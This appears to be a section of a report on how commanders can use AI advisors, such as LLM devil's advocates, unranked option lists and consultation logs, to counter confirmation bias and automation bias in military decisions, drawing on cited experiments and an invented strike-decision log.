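Organisations have long used a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a plan whatever they really think. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared this practice with real disagreement in a study of 201 employees and managers in three-person groups. In some groups everyone favoured the same option at the start, while others included a dissenter. Some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop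 groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

Recording staff officers' first views could help a commander find real disagreement. If two of his six officers privately favoured another route, he can ask them to argue for it instead of ordering someone who agrees with him to do so.

Some methods of formal dissent take longer than others. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan than groups that debated two opposing positions.

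An AI can raise objections without the career risk that a person might face. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI in this role with 120 groups of two or three people, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw an AI's recommendation, discussed the case and voted. In most groups, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout.

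Of the four chatbot versions tested, only the one that opposed the AI's recommendation and took part throughout made groups significantly more accurate. That result was borderline, and with four versions there was almost a one-in-five chance that at least one would appear to work by luck alone. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, the error a devil's advocate should prevent.

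People in the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also wrote longer discussions and thought less of their teammates' contributions. An army that asked its staff which procedure they found helpful could therefore drop the most accurate one.

Rank makes dissent harder. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an AI could help in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one outnumbered "junior". When the AI posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the AI also reworded the junior's private objections and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study examined participation and how people felt, so it does not show whether the groups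 made better decisions.

None of these experiments compared a human with a machine in the same role. On this evidence, a commander should prefer a colleague who really disagrees, and use a machine when everyone already agrees or nobody dares to object.

### Options without a ranking

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, want military AI to work as an "option generator" that offers several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each. They oppose offering only one because they think a single option becomes the voice of authority. They also want the AI to supply neutral facts. In 2005, US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in Haditha, Iraq, after failing to notice, among other things, that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of explosives. Software might have pointed out the light load and reminded the Marines of the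 rules of engagement, while leaving the decision to them.

French and Lindsay do not say whether the AI may rank its options. Leaving out the ranking would further reduce the AI's authority, but could also lead officers to make worse choices. Suppose a system would rank the best of four routes first 80% of the time, and an officer given an unranked list would choose the best route 60% of the time. Hiding the ranking could then result in up to 20 fewer good choices in 100. The software could instead show its ranking after the officer has recorded a choice.

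An unranked list mainly protects people who have no preference. A commander who has already settled on the northern route will find it on the list and can then tell his superiors that the AI proposed it.

French and Lindsay argue their case without an experiment, and one of their main examples is disputed. They say that the *Vincennes* crew trusted an Aegis system that had misidentified the airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew overrode a correct identification. A less authoritative display might have helped if French and Lindsay are right, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, the crew needed one that was harder to ignore.

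### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Explanations can overcome people's reluctance to trust a machine. In the Israeli strike experiments, more detailed information removed participants' preference for human over machine intelligence. That is an improvement only if the machine intelligence was reliable enough to justify the extra trust.

An explanation that makes officers adopt the AI's answer more often, whether it is right or wrong, has an effect like showing them the advice first. Their decisions improve if the AI is right in most disagreements and get worse otherwise. An explanation reliably helps only if it also makes wrong advice easier to spot.

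Berger and colleagues found no consistent sign of that across 16 experimental conditions with explanations. Dermatologists who received an explanation with the AI's diagnosis did no better than those who received only the diagnosis. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons and less accurate in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were barely more accurate than chance.

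A confidence display lets users rely on some of a system's answers more than others, provided the numbers are accurate. An army can check them against outcomes: if a system gives 200 identifications a confidence of 90%, about 180 should turn out to be right. People's own confidence also helps predict whether they are right. After reading a debate in Carro's experiment, participants were right 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A headquarters could therefore send decisions its staff are less confident about to a second person.

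Training has had mixed results. Skitka's student participants followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation errors, but they missed just as many events when the aid failed to flag them. The West Point cadets also followed wrong advice less often than civilians, though their education may not be the reason. Training that teaches only suspicion of machines could give a commander who has already made up his mind another excuse to dismiss an AI's objection.

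French and Lindsay worry that people who rely on software lose the skill to notice its mistakes. They point out that the US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars and later restored it, partly because the skill helps sailors recognise a faulty GPS. Analysts could similarly spend one day a month reading images unaided. They would work more slowly that day, but the army would learn how accurate they are on their own, which it needs to know before deciding how much they should defer to the software.

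### What official texts require

Official texts deal more with trusting machines too much than with using them to confirm a decision. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for steps to minimise unintended bias in the systems, but does not mention confirmation-seeking.

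The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Software that leaves the decision to an officer is largely outside that subject, as it is outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 strategy for AI education divides personnel into six groups by what they need to learn, from leaders to ordinary users. An officer could complete the training for his group, understand how a language model works, and still ask it only for reasons to do what he has already chosen.

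### A consultation log

A log can show whether an officer did this if it records his view and his question as well as the AI's answer. In this invented example, a commander is considering a strike on a warehouse.

| Time | Entry | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | First view | Strike tonight. Confidence 70%. "Advice could change my mind." |
| 02:14 | Question, from a duty officer who has not seen the first view | "Compare striking the warehouse tonight, watching it until dawn and leaving it alone. Give the best reasons for and against each. What information is missing?" |
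| 02:16 | AI's answer | Watch until dawn. The newest image of the interior is 19 days old, and two of the five trucks outside carry a food company's markings. |
| 02:31 | Check | A drone confirms the markings on both trucks. |
| 02:34 | Final decision | Watch until dawn. Confidence that a strike tonight is best: 35%. "The markings, and the age of the image." |

The consultation took 24 minutes, most of them spent on the drone. Judging by the log, the answer seems to have mattered, because it raised the doubt that the drone then confirmed. But the commander might have thought of the trucks himself by 02:34, and a single log isn't enough to rule that out.

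A larger set of logs could show whether the AI's advice changes decisions, if some officers did not see the answer before deciding. Suppose an army collects 300 logs during exercises. The AI answers every time, but in 100 consultations chosen at random, the software hides its answer until the officer has made a final decision. These officers get as much time to reconsider as those who see the answer.

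| | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 200 | 100 |
| AI's answer differed from the first view | 80 | 40 |
| Officer switched to the AI's option | 16 (20%) | 3 (7.5%) |

The hidden answers show how often officers would have switched to the AI's option just by reconsidering. Subtracting 7.5% from 20% suggests that the advice itself changed 12.5% of the decisions in which it contradicted the officer. Since the AI contradicted officers in 40% of consultations, it changed about 5% of all decisions. With so few logs, the true figure could be anything from almost zero to about 25% rather than 12.5%, so the army would need to collect more logs.

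The organisers of an exercise could use the same logs to separate officers who had settled on an option from those who only leaned towards one. Of the 80 who saw a contrary answer, perhaps 50 had written that they did not expect to change their minds, and two of those 50 switched, compared with 14 of the other 30. Because the organisers know which option was best, they could also count how many of the 16 switches were improvements.

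Officers will fill in the log honestly only if they do not expect it to count against them. An officer who thinks a promotion board will read it may record 50% confidence every time, or look at the AI's answer before writing his "first" view. The software can prevent the latter by locking his entry before it shows the answer. During real operations, few armies would withhold an answer that might save lives, so operational logs could show how often officers moved towards the AI's advice but not how many would have changed their minds in the same way without it.
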